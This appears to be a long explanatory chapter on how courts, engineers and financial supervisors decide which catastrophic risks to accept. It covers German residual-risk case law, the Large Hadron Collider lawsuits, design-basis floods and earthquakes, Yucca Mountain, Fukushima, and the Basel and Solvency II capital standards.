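The court's main reason was that a fixed limit would go out of date. A statute can require companies to follow "generally recognized technical rules". Officials then only need to find out what most practitioners think, but those rules lag behind new technology. A statute can also require the "state of the art", which includes methods not yet in general use. The Atomic Energy Act went further and referred to scientific knowledge, so when scientists discover a new hazard, the required precautions become stricter without a change in the law. The court called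 this "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" and thought rigid rules would be a step backwards for safety.

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour, by contrast, stays the same when engineers learn to make aircraft safer. But with a fixed number, like the Dutch limit, neighbours know how much risk the law allows, while the farmer at Kalkar had to argue about what science required. The court accepted this uncertainty because the alternatives were impractical rules or no rules at all.

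The court said that the chance of an accident must be as low as possible, and must be lower "as the type and consequences of harm become more serious". It didn't say how much lower. If a regulator accepts a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person and wants to keep the expected number of deaths constant, it can accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing a million. The court's rule is compatible with that formula, and also with one that is far stricter about large accidents.

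Nobody can reduce the chance of an accident to zero, so the Act allowed a licence even when future damage was not absolutely impossible. The courts draw the line at "practical reason". The uncertainties beyond it come from the limits of human knowledge, and all citizens must bear them as part of living in a technological society. The legal scholar Jens Kersten emphasises in *A Farewell to Residual Risk?* (2012) that this line can move. The Constitutional Court recognised in 1978 that knowledge based on experience is only approximate and that any new experience may correct it. The state must therefore keep looking for dangers, and if it finds one, parliament may have to reconsider its decision.

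### The collider order

The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator near Geneva, run by the European physics laboratory CERN. A German woman living in Zurich feared that its collisions would create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth, in the worst case within five years. She asked the German courts to make the government, as a CERN member state, press for lower collision energies, which older accelerators had already used safely. Two administrative courts rejected her claim, and she complained to the Constitutional Court that Germany was failing to protect her life.

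The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) rejected the complaint as inadmissible, but first explained what the state owes its citizens. The greater the potential harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project could have a result of "apocalyptic" proportions, current science and technology must practically exclude that result. The state's duties depend on how well founded the fear is:

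| State of the science | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| Reasonable doubt about whether harm will occur | Make every effort to recognise the danger early |
| A comprehensible possibility of catastrophe that scientists discuss, or that experts cannot wholly exclude | Take suitable precautions, or refrain if the state itself is taking part |
| A merely hypothetical chain of causes, beyond reasonable doubt | Nothing more, because this is residual risk |

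The word "comprehensible" limits the requirement in the second row. Someone who wants the state to act must first explain, in terms that experts can examine, how the catastrophe could happen. Without this limit, the requirement would seem impossible to satisfy, because a careful scientist will hardly ever rule anything out completely.

The complainant had part of such an explanation. Physicists were discussing a theory of gravity on which the collider might create miniature black holes, and some hoped it would. But most thought these would evaporate immediately. Even if they didn't, cosmic rays had always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without doing damage. Physicists also pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense stars that would not exist if such black holes could destroy them.

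The complainant attacked the theory of evaporation, but the collider's safety did not depend on it. Her prediction that the world would end also required mechanisms she called "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", which by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline. She also argued that the government had to disprove the danger by experiment. The court replied that a person can't substantiate a warning by demanding that the state refute it. It also held that general distrust of the laws of physics wasn't enough, and that she had to address the arguments against her. If courts accepted warnings that nobody could test independently, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a disaster it might cause.

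She also relied on the size of the harm, but the court held that even the destruction of the Earth did not excuse her from showing a coherent connection between the experiment and the disaster. The case differed from Kalkar because the dispute was over whether the collider posed any hazard at all. In Kalkar, nobody disputed that a reactor contains deadly radioactive material, and the question was whether engineers could control it.

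I think the court was right on this point, because otherwise a person with no evidence could always win by threatening something worse.

 

The order is weaker on whose opinion the government may trust. The complainant objected that the government had simply adopted the majority view among physicists. The court answered that officials must consider all tenable scientific opinions but need not follow every one, and may rely on proven knowledge. It did not ask how many of those physicists had a stake in the experiment.

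### Deliberate aircraft crashes

The nuclear cases show which risks judges accept when the hazard is real. In a case about the spent-fuel store at the Unterweser nuclear plant, the Federal Administrative Court (2012) held that a deliberate aircraft crash does not count as residual risk, so the operator must take precautions against one.

The same court reached a different result for part of another plant in *Decommissioning and dismantling licence under atomic energy law* (2021). The Isar 1 reactor in Bavaria had stopped producing power in 2011, and in 2017 the authorities licensed the first phase of its dismantling. The plan included new storage areas for low- and medium-level radioactive material, some of them outdoors. An environmental association objected that the licence did not protect these areas against a terrorist attack using an airliner.

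The court held that the authorities could treat an attack on these storage areas as residual risk. The areas contained less dangerous material and had little symbolic value. The site also had much better targets, including a spent-fuel store, a second reactor that was still running, and the Isar 1 reactor building, which still contained fuel when the authorities granted the licence. The court found it "utterly inconceivable" that terrorists would choose the storage areas instead.

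The lower court had gone further and classed a crash on the old reactor building as residual risk too, reasoning that a plant shut for five years was no longer a good target. The Federal Administrative Court called this a legal error, because closing the plant made an attack less likely but did not put it "beyond all likelihood", especially while fuel remained inside. The association still lost, because the existing operating licence covered the building and the dismantling licence did not reopen the question.

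The argument that attackers would choose better targets depends on something more dangerous standing next to the storage areas, so it weakens as the operators remove the fuel and close the other reactor. The argument that an attack on the storage areas would do little damage does not have this problem, and is the better reason for the result.

### Collider suits in other courts

Opponents of the collider also sued elsewhere, but no court ruled on whether it was safe. The legal scholar Eric Johnson describes these cases in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). A Swiss court dismissed one because a treaty gives CERN immunity. The European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to order a halt and gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued to make the US government, which had helped pay for the collider, prepare an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote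 that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she dismissed the suit in 2008 because American involvement was too limited to require a statement.

Johnson thinks a court could in principle stop such an experiment. In a 1946 case about a Kentucky coal mine that might cause a landslide onto a railway, a federal appeals court said it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that standard would forbid railways as well as mines. The case also resembles Kalkar more than the collider, because nobody doubted that landslides happen.

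The harder problem is how a judge should assess the danger. Johnson argues that cost-benefit analysis gives no stable answer, and uses Judge Richard Posner's calculation for an earlier collider in New York as an example. Posner assumed benefits of $2.1 billion, costs of $1.7 billion, and a one-in-a-million chance over ten years of a loss worth $500 trillion:

$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − ($500 trillion ÷ 1,000,000) = −$0.1 billion.

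Johnson raised the benefits to $3 billion and lowered the value of each life from $50,000 to $35,000, which cut the loss to about $180 trillion. The result became a gain of $1.1 billion. Both sets of inputs were largely guesses, so the calculation could justify either decision.

Expert evidence poses a problem because the people who understand the experiment usually want it to go ahead. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson notes that all five members of the group that assessed the collider's safety came from CERN's theory division. One CERN physicist who worked on the safety question later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion".

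Experts can also be wrong. Suppose they calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious mistake. If the chance of disaster given a mistake is also one in 1,000, the possibility of a mistake adds one in a million to the total, which is 1,000 times the calculated risk. Johnson concludes that very low calculated probabilities mean little. That is true of the calculated figure, but a flawed safety argument does not make an experiment dangerous, and the chance of disaster assumed here if the argument is mistaken could be far too high or too low.

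Johnson's solution is for judges to examine the people and the process behind the safety assessment. In *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (2021), he proposes that they consider five things:

- whether the underlying theory is new or changing quickly
- how likely the work is to contain errors, given the novelty of its models and the number of its assumptions
- whether the scientists' culture makes them too ready to believe that all is well
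- whether the assessors are independent
- whether anyone may have lied or faked results.

The collider does badly on the first test. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 theorists showed that this one might. CERN then relied on the argument that any such black hole would evaporate. After a respected physicist questioned this, CERN moved in 2008 to an argument based partly on white dwarfs. Johnson takes these changes as a reason for doubt, but scientists should also replace weak arguments with stronger ones. He found no sign of dishonesty in the safety work, and in 2009 he declined to say whether a judge should stop the collider.

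Johnson also argues that courts should not dismiss such claims as de minimis. He accepts dismissal when the worst outcome is a single death, but thinks that even a very low probability matters when millions could die. The German court agrees that larger harms call for more caution, but it wants a coherent account of the danger first, whereas Johnson would let a plaintiff succeed by showing that the reassurances are unreliable.

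Johnson's tests are good at showing when a safety assurance is untrustworthy, but they are a poor guide to whether an experiment is dangerous. Almost any experiment at the frontier of physics involves new theory and assessors who know the experimenters, so a judge who applied the tests strictly would stop many harmless ones. Johnson wants both sides to be able to win, but doesn't say how much weight each factor should have. The tests would work better as a check on how the government assessed the risk. German law already requires the state to exhaust the available sources of knowledge and to have experts assess the risk, and a judge could reasonably ask whether those experts were independent without deciding who is right about black holes.

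### A threshold, a standard of evidence or a division of labour?

The German doctrine contains elements of all three, but it is mainly a standard of evidence. Probability sometimes settles a case. According to the newsletter Strahlentelex, after the Fukushima accident of 2011 Berlin's environment department classed an aircraft crash on the city's research reactor as residual risk because it expected one about once in ten million years. No law sets that figure as the limit, and the rule from Kalkar implies that a reactor capable of doing more damage would need a lower probability limit. There is no reliable frequency for deliberate attacks, so the judges in the Isar case reasoned about what terrorists would want.

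In the collider case the court asked whether the complainant had a scientific argument, and did not estimate the chance of disaster. A court using this test can therefore treat two dangers with the same true probability differently if scientists have worked out a mechanism for only one of them. That is defensible, because without a mechanism nobody has much basis for estimating the probability. But the test gives little protection against a danger that nobody has studied, unless the government takes its duty to investigate seriously.

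The licensing authority is the first to decide whether a danger is remote enough to accept. This must be decided case by case, as the Federal Administrative Court (2008) held when it sent an earlier nuclear dispute back to a court in Schleswig. In a case about stored nuclear fuel, the Bavarian Higher Administrative Court (2024) considered scenarios including armour-piercing weapons and the deliberate crash of an Airbus A380. It held that if the authority has investigated adequately, judges may check its assessment only for arbitrariness. The correction about the Isar 1 reactor building shows that this deference has limits.

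Parliament has more freedom than either. It may decide to stop accepting a residual risk, even though a citizen cannot compel the state to remove it. A few months after Fukushima, parliament closed eight reactors and set dates for closing the rest, although the government's ethics commission had found that the accident changed how people saw the risks, not the risks themselves. Kersten argues that parliament could prohibit nuclear power because of the residual risk alone, without any new hazard. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the phase-out law.

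## Which extreme events may engineers leave out of a design?

Engineers usually pick a yearly probability and leave out events rarer than that. For many American levees the figure is one in 100, and for European nuclear plants it is one in 10,000. The rules for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada exclude events with a yearly chance below one in 100 million. The figures differ mainly because some failures do far more damage than others. Engineers have to estimate the frequency of events that may never have been recorded, and their estimates can be badly wrong. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan was prepared for a tsunami less than half as high as the one that hit it in 2011.

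### From return period to design rule

The return period of an event is one divided by its yearly probability. To find the size of the 100-year flood, hydrologists take each year's highest flow at a river gauge, fit a curve to those values, and read off the flow the river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. Engineers then convert this flow into the water level the levee must hold back.

The term "100-year flood" makes it sound as if such floods keep to a schedule. If the yearly chance is p and each year is independent, the chance of at least one in n years is

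1 − (1 − p)^n.

A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, so the chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%, according to *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* from the US Geological Survey (USGS). USGS runs more than 7,500 river gauges, so on average about 75 should record a 100-year flood each year. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between ten-year floods ranged from four to 28 years.

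The US government chose the 1% flood in the 1960s as the basis for its flood insurance programme. According to USGS, officials thought it struck a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too much. The flood maps described in FEMA's *What Are Flood Maps?* mark the areas where the yearly chance of flooding is 1% or more, and owners there who have a federally backed mortgage must buy flood insurance. A house just outside the line, with a yearly chance of 0.9%, still has a 24% chance of flooding over a 30-year mortgage, which is not trivial. The line marks where the government stops requiring insurance, and it is a mistake to assume that houses beyond it are safe.

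### Why the values differ

The table gives typical values. Actual requirements vary with the site and the country.

| Structure | Typical design event | Chance of a larger one in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Many US levees | 100-year flood | 39% |
| US levees around cities | Roughly the 500-year flood | 10% |
| Ordinary buildings in Europe | 475-year earthquake | 10% |
| Ordinary buildings in the US (to prevent collapse) | 2,475-year earthquake | 2% |
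| British dams above towns | 10,000-year flood | 0.5% |
| European nuclear plants | 10,000-year natural hazard | 0.5% |

The 475-year and 2,475-year return periods used for earthquakes come from round probabilities over 50 years, which is roughly the life of a building. A 475-year earthquake has a 10% chance of occurring in that time, and a 2,475-year earthquake has a 2% chance.

American codes moved from the 475-year earthquake to the 2,475-year earthquake around 2000 because the older rule gave very uneven protection. The 2,475-year shaking is only about 1.5 times as strong as the 475-year shaking in coastal California, but it can be three or more times as strong in parts of the central and eastern United States. A building designed for the 475-year earthquake would probably survive the larger one in Los Angeles but might collapse in Memphis. The codes now start from the 2,475-year shaking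 and let engineers design for two-thirds of it, on the assumption that a sound building can take about 1.5 times its design load before it collapses. Since 2010 they have also adjusted the figures to aim for a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years. This is an improvement, because a return period alone doesn't show how much stronger a rarer earthquake would be.

City levees have to hold back the "standard project flood", which is the flood that the worst weather reasonably characteristic of the region would cause. Adler notes that in practice this is about the 500-year flood. After a flood from the sea killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the Dutch adopted a much stricter standard of one in 10,000 a year for the coast of their most populous provinces. Much of that land lies below sea level, so floodwater would not drain away by itself.

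A dam needs a stricter standard than most levees because it can make a flood worse. When a river overtops a levee, the town behind it gets roughly the flood it would have had without the levee, but a failing dam also releases its reservoir. For dams that could kill many people, American engineers commonly use the "probable maximum flood", the largest they think could reasonably occur at the site. They can't avoid probabilities this way, because nobody can prove that a larger storm is impossible. In *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), the National Academies recommended redefining the rainfall estimate used to calculate this flood as an amount with an extremely low yearly chance of being exceeded.

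Nuclear plants have a similar standard for natural hazards, but they also need defences that work in events more severe than the standard covers. If a plant melted down in every earthquake larger than the 10,000-year one, earthquakes alone would bring its risk of core damage to one in 10,000 a year, the NRC's target for all causes combined.

### Screening out aircraft

Nuclear engineers call the events that a plant must withstand its "design basis". Safety equipment must cope with these events even under pessimistic assumptions, such as the failure of one component. Anything rarer or more severe is "beyond design basis", and regulators set less demanding requirements for it. Other industries draw a similar line. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer explains that risk assessors in oil and gas look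 for the worst "credible" scenario, such as an exploding reactor vessel but not a meteor strike.

For accidental aircraft crashes, the NRC's reviewers use a number. A plant need not be designed for a crash if the chance that one causes a serious release of radiation is below about one in ten million a year. For aircraft passing overhead, the reviewers estimate the chance of a hit as

P = C × N × A ÷ w,

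where C is the crash rate per mile flown, N is the number of flights a year, A is the effective area of the plant, and w is the width of the air corridor. The guidance gives a crash rate of four in ten billion per mile for airliners. With 50,000 flights a year, a plant of 0.02 square miles and a corridor ten miles wide, P is four in 100 million a year. The plant passes even if every hit would cause a release.

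This calculation is reasonable for accidents because crashes are common enough to count, but it is useless for deliberate attacks. In 2009 the NRC began requiring designers of new reactors to show that if a large airliner hit the plant, the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact. It treated the attack as a beyond-design-basis event.

In December 2025 the NRC proposed to let this requirement expire on 8 January 2027, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025). The agency said it had never quantified the rule's benefits and now thought they did not justify the cost. But the benefits depend on how likely an attack is, which cannot be estimated from crash statistics. German courts, which lacked the same evidence, refused to treat an airliner attack on a spent-fuel store as a risk that citizens must accept.

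### A million years at Yucca Mountain

The lowest cutoff in this field comes from the rules for Yucca Mountain, where the US government planned to bury spent nuclear fuel. To get a licence, the Department of Energy had to predict the radiation doses that people nearby might receive in the distant future. Its analysts listed many things that could affect the repository, such as earthquakes, volcanoes and corrosion, then removed the least likely.

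Under EPA's original 2001 rule, engineers could leave out any event with less than one chance in 10,000 of happening within 10,000 years. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year limit on the analysis because Congress had told EPA to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which had recommended protecting people at the time of peak dose, however late that came, as long as the geology remained stable. NRC's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009) recounts the case.

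EPA extended the analysis to a million years but kept the same yearly cutoff of one in 100 million. An event at the cutoff has a 0.01% chance of happening in 10,000 years and a 1% chance in a million, so the extension excluded events up to 100 times as likely to happen during the period analyzed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010) requires analysts to leave out events below this cutoff, stating that the assessments "shall not include consideration" of them. The separate groundwater test has a cutoff of one in 100,000 a year, which excludes events with nearly a 10% chance of happening in 10,000 years.

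Some commenters wanted EPA to lower the main cutoff to one in ten billion a year, to match the longer period. Others saw no need for a cutoff, because the analysis multiplies each dose by its probability, so an improbable event would add little to the result. EPA replied in the Federal Register (2008) that this would bring pure speculation into the analysis. An event with a yearly chance of one in ten billion has less than an even chance of having happened since the Earth formed. The rocks at the site are only 10 to 12 million years old, so they could hold no evidence about many such events.

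That is a good argument against one in ten billion, but it also counts against EPA's own figure of one in 100 million. An event with that yearly chance has only about a 10% chance of happening in ten million years, so the local rocks would probably show no trace of it either. EPA conceded that estimating probabilities this low was "a significant challenge" and called the threshold a policy judgement.

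Researchers' estimates of the yearly chance of a volcanic eruption through the store ranged from one in a million to about five in ten billion, so some were above the cutoff and others below it. The Department of Energy's central estimate was 1.7 in 100 million, so the department had to include eruptions. If the estimate had been half as large, the department would have left them out.

The rule also applies to each event separately. If analysts exclude 100 independent kinds of event, each just below the cutoff, the chance that at least one of them happens within a million years is about 63%. Analysts could even get such a list by splitting one hazard into many narrow types. Excluding the events would do little harm if they barely affected the doses, but analysts who exclude them don't find out whether that is true.

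EPA did consider combinations of rare events. It argued that two independent ones would coincide so seldom that they would change the result only if they did enormously more damage together than separately. But hazards are not always independent, since an earthquake can cause a landslide, a fire or a flood.

The Yucca Mountain store may never open. The Trump administration is urging Congress to abandon it and look for states that volunteer to take the waste, according to *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026). The general federal rule for other waste stores still used the older wording, one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years, in the copy CustomsMobile checked in August 2026.

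### Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built Fukushima Daiichi on a coastal bluff about 35 metres high. It cut the ground under the first four reactors down to ten metres above sea level, both to reach solid rock and to make pumping seawater for cooling cheaper. TEPCO originally designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. It later raised the figure to 5.7 metres and then, in 2009, to 6.1. Japan had no numerical probability limit for tsunamis, and TEPCO's method relied mainly on earthquakes in the historical record.

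On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The reactors shut down and the emergency generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami reached a height of around 15 metres at the site. It flooded generators, switchboards and batteries, many of them in basements, and only one of the site's 13 emergency generators kept supplying power. Three reactor cores melted, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

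Hardly anyone had expected a magnitude 9 earthquake in the area, but there was evidence that a tsunami could be much higher than six metres. Geologists had found sand on the Sendai plain, north of the plant, that a tsunami in 869 had carried kilometres inland. In 2001, Minoura and colleagues used older layers of sand to estimate that such tsunamis came every 800 to 1,100 years. In 2002, a government committee warned that a large, tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. It estimated the chance for any particular stretch at about 6% in 30 years, or one in 500 a year.

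TEPCO's engineers applied this forecast to the plant in 2008 and calculated a maximum tsunami height of 15.7 metres. Managers asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further and left the defences unchanged in the meantime. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

TEPCO had reason to doubt the forecast, since many experts disputed it and the committee itself had little confidence in the probability. But doubt about a forecast doesn't reduce the risk to zero. If TEPCO had given the forecast only a 10% chance of being right, and ignored every other source of large tsunamis, the yearly chance of a large tsunami would still have been one in 5,000, twice what European regulators accept for a natural hazard that a plant is not designed for.

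A better argument is that acting on the forecast would have made no difference. Japan's Supreme Court relied on it in 2022 in ruling that the government did not have to compensate evacuees. The majority reasoned that TEPCO would have built a seawall to fit the 2008 calculation, and that the real tsunami would probably have flooded the plant anyway because it was much larger and came from a different direction. One judge, Mamoru Miura, dissented, arguing that TEPCO could also have made the buildings watertight.

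Miura's view makes more sense as engineering. A wall works only if someone predicted the wave correctly, whereas a watertight generator room or a spare generator up the hill helps against many different waves. At the Tokai plant further south, the owner had recently raised the wall around its seawater pumps in response to a local government forecast. The work was almost finished when the tsunami came, and the plant lost only one of its three emergency generators.

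### Short records and steep damage

Fukushima's designers had a few decades of measurements and some centuries of written history, and river engineers often have less. A 100-year record has a 37% chance of containing no 100-year flood, and a designer who uses it to estimate the 10,000-year flood has to extrapolate to a return period 100 times the length of the record. Even estimates of the 100-year flood are uncertain. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS gives a 90% range of 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second, so the top of the range is more than 50% higher than the bottom.

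Past floods may also be a poor guide to future ones. New roads and roofs send rain into rivers faster, and a warming climate changes how much rain falls. If the yearly chance of what used to be the 100-year flood doubles to 2%, a levee built to hold back that flood no longer meets the 100-year standard, and the chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage rises from 26% to 45%.

These errors matter most where damage rises steeply just past the design level, which nuclear engineers call a "cliff edge". At Fukushima Daiichi, a nine-metre tsunami would have flooded the seawater pumps near the shore, which was already a serious failure. Water above ten metres could also reach the generators and switchboards. The backup systems were meant to fail independently, but they stood at similar heights, so one flood disabled nearly all of them. The earthquake had already cut the power lines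 that the generators were meant to back up.

### Margins and emergency plans

A structure may survive an event that engineers left out of its design. Engineers assume weaker steel and heavier loads than they expect, so most structures can survive somewhat more than their design event. In August 2011 an earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna nuclear plant harder than its design allowed for, but inspectors found no significant damage to its safety systems. During a 2007 earthquake in Japan, some of the shaking at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant was more than twice the design value, but the reactors shut down safely.

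The three feet of height that the Army Corps of Engineers traditionally added to its levees serves a similar purpose. The uncertainty about the 100-year flood on the Big Piney River amounts to 2.25 feet of water, so the extra three feet would cover it.

Margins against flooding are less dependable than margins against shaking, because a generator meant to stay dry has no further protection once water reaches it. The margin is just the height of the ground. The Onagawa plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a tsunami of about 13 metres. It survived largely because its builders had put it nearly 15 metres above the sea, although they had originally estimated a tsunami of only about three metres.

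After Fukushima, regulators accepted that they could not list every extreme event in advance, and required plants to prepare for the loss of vital functions whatever the cause. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to plan for losing all normal and emergency AC power and their usual source of cooling water at the same time. Operators must first rely on installed equipment such as batteries, then bring in portable pumps and generators kept on the site, and finally get help from outside. Japan's new regulator went further and, since 2013, has required plants to assume a tsunami larger than any on record in the area and to prepare for severe accidents.

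This approach removes much of the need to guess the right probability, but the portable equipment must itself survive the disaster. The NRC had also told plants to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods, and some of the recalculated hazards exceeded what the plants were designed to withstand. In 2019 the commissioners voted three to two against a general requirement to protect the emergency equipment against these larger hazards. The equipment may therefore be well protected only against floods that the plant could have withstood without it.

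The NRC may soon change where it draws the line between the two classes of event. Its July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in the agency's general regulations and use "determinate and data-backed thresholds" to sort events between them. President Trump had ordered the agency to focus on "credible, realistic risks". The final rule is due in December, according to Marlin's (2026) forum summary, *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*.

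Fixed thresholds would make the NRC's decisions more consistent and spare designers some arguments about far-fetched accidents. The risk is that officials may interpret "data-backed" too narrowly. At Fukushima, an estimate based on well-documented earthquakes put the tsunami height at 6.1 metres, while one based on a disputed forecast put it at 15.7 metres.

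## How unlikely a loss must banks and insurers be able to survive?

An insurer in the European Union must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. For bank loans, the international standard aims for enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 1,000. Capital is the amount by which a firm's assets exceed its debts, so it absorbs losses before the firm's creditors lose anything. Holding enough capital to cover every conceivable loss would cost too much, so supervisors must choose how unlikely a loss to guard against, much as levee designers do with floods.

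### Two ways to measure a bad year

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a firm will exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. At the 99.5% level over one year,

VaR = the smallest amount x for which P(loss in the year > x) ≤ 0.5%.

This says nothing about how much larger than x the loss could be. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst cases. Formally, it averages VaR over every level u from the chosen level c up to 1:

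ES(c) = 1/(1 − c) × ∫ VaR(u) du, for u from c to 1.

Suppose one insurer covers cars all over a country and another covers houses along a single earthquake fault.

| | Chance per year | Car insurer | Earthquake insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Bad year | 0.6% | €100 million | €100 million |
| Very bad year | 0.4% | €120 million | €2,000 million |
| **VaR at 99.5%** | | €100 million | €100 million |
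| **ES at 99%** | | €108 million | €860 million |

Both have a 0.4% chance of losing more than €100 million, which is within the 0.5% allowed, so their VaR is the same. The expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. For the earthquake insurer, that is 0.6 × €100 million + 0.4 × €2,000 million, or €860 million.

VaR can also make a concentrated bet look safe. If a bank lends €200 million to one borrower who has a 0.4% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing, its 99.5% VaR is zero. If it splits the money between two such borrowers who default independently, the chance of at least one default is about 0.8%, and VaR rises to €100 million. Expected shortfall at the same level sensibly falls, from €160 million to about €100 million.

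### The main standards

The Basel standards for banks come from an international committee of supervisors, and member countries turn them into law. Solvency II is the EU's regime for insurers, and Switzerland has its own test.

| Standard | Measure | Period | Losses covered | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, credit risk | VaR at 99.9% | One year | Borrowers defaulting | 3.09 |
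| Basel, market risk | ES at 97.5% | Ten days or more | Falls in the value of trading positions | 2.34 |
| Solvency II | VaR at 99.5% | One year | All quantifiable risks of an insurer | 2.58 |
| Swiss Solvency Test | ES at 99% | One year | Market, credit and insurance risks | 2.67 |

The last column shows how far above the average loss each level would lie if losses followed a bell curve. The Swiss test is about 3% stricter than Solvency II on that assumption, but more than eight times as strict for the earthquake insurer.

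The legal text, in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, covers an insurer's existing policies and the new business it expects to write over the next 12 months. Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2024) describes a "ladder of intervention" between this requirement and a second, much lower minimum. An insurer that falls below the requirement can stay open but must give its supervisor a recovery plan, and one that stays below the minimum loses its licence. The 99.5% figure therefore marks the point at which supervisors step in, while the insurer should still have money left.

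### Inside the 99.9% formula

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the calculation for banks that use their own estimates of credit risk. A bank should cover its average yearly losses from interest and provisions, so it needs capital only for losses above the average. For a one-year loan, the capital required per pound lent is

K = LGD × { N[ (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R) ] − PD }.

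PD is the borrower's probability of default in an average year, and LGD is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. N converts a number of standard deviations on a bell curve into a probability, and G does the reverse. R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes depend on one shared factor, which the Committee interprets as the state of the global economy.

For loans to large companies with a 1% chance of default and a 45% loss on each default, the formula sets R at about 0.19. In the worst year in 1,000, 14% of the borrowers default instead of 1%, and the bank needs capital of 0.45 × (14% − 1%), or 5.9% of the loans.

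How often the capital would run out depends heavily on R. If the true value of R were 0.30, the same capital would run out about once in 210 years. The mistake would be hard to notice because it shows up only in very bad years.

### Where the levels came from

The Basel Committee conceded that 99.9% "might seem rather high" but justified it on the grounds that some of what then counted as capital absorbed losses poorly and that banks' estimates were bound to contain errors. The Committee also wanted the new formulas to leave the total capital in the banking system roughly unchanged, so it added a multiplier of 1.06.

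Banks and regulators also used credit ratings as a reference point. Before Basel II, a bank that wanted an AA rating would hold enough capital to have a 99.97% chance of surviving the year, because about 0.03% of AA companies had defaulted each year. Britain's Financial Services Authority used 99.5% for insurers before Solvency II, and compared it to a BBB rating, the lowest "investment grade" category. The comparison was generous, since 99.5% leaves a 0.5% chance of failure, and companies rated BBB have historically defaulted at a rate below 0.2% a year. A one-in-1,000 chance falls between the historical default rates of companies rated A and BBB.

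A credit rating helps lenders decide whether to lend to a company, but it doesn't measure the damage the company's failure would do to everyone else. A supervisor who bases a required level of safety on credit ratings therefore still needs a separate reason to think that level is right for the public.

### Who bears the rest

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than their investment, however far losses exceed the insurer's capital. The two insurers above are therefore equally risky to a shareholder who put up €100 million of capital. Policyholders are much worse off with the earthquake insurer, which is €1.9 billion short in a very bad year, compared with €20 million for the car insurer. VaR measures what matters to shareholders, but supervisors set capital requirements mainly to protect other people.

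When a bank fails, bondholders and large depositors bear losses after shareholders do. Guarantee funds, financed mainly by other banks, repay depositors up to $250,000 in the United States and €100,000 in the EU. The EU has no common fund for insurance policyholders, so their protection depends on the country. Taxpayers may have to cover losses that are too large for these arrangements. In 2008 and 2009 the US government committed up to $182 billion to rescue the insurance group AIG. The government eventually made a profit, but taxpayers would have borne any loss.

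### Firms that fail together

A country with 100 banks, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in any year, loses one bank every ten years on average. If the failures are independent, banks nearly always fail one at a time, and a guarantee fund can pay the depositors while a healthy bank takes over the branches. If the banks all hold similar loans, they may instead survive for centuries and then all fail in the same year. The average number of failures is the same, but no healthy bank is left to take over, and businesses across the country lose their credit.

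The Basel formula comes close to assuming the second case. It treats each bank as so well diversified that only the common factor matters, so banks with similar loans and only the minimum capital would all exhaust it in the same one-in-1,000 year. A limit that looks strict for one bank is then also the limit for the whole system, where much more is at stake. The formula also leaves out the ways banks cause losses at other banks. For example, a bank that sells assets to raise cash lowers their price, which causes losses at other banks that hold them.

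In 2010 the Basel Committee estimated that each of its member countries had had a banking crisis every 20 to 25 years on average. A crisis doesn't require every bank to fail, so this rate is only loosely comparable with one in 1,000, but it is far higher.

After 2008, regulators added a capital surcharge for the largest and most complex banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026). The Federal Reserve's method, published in 2015, is meant to equalise the expected damage from failure across these banks. If a giant bank's failure would do five times as much harm as an ordinary large bank's, the giant should be a fifth as likely to fail. This is a better principle than one confidence level for every institution, though it requires estimating the damage.

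### What 2008 showed

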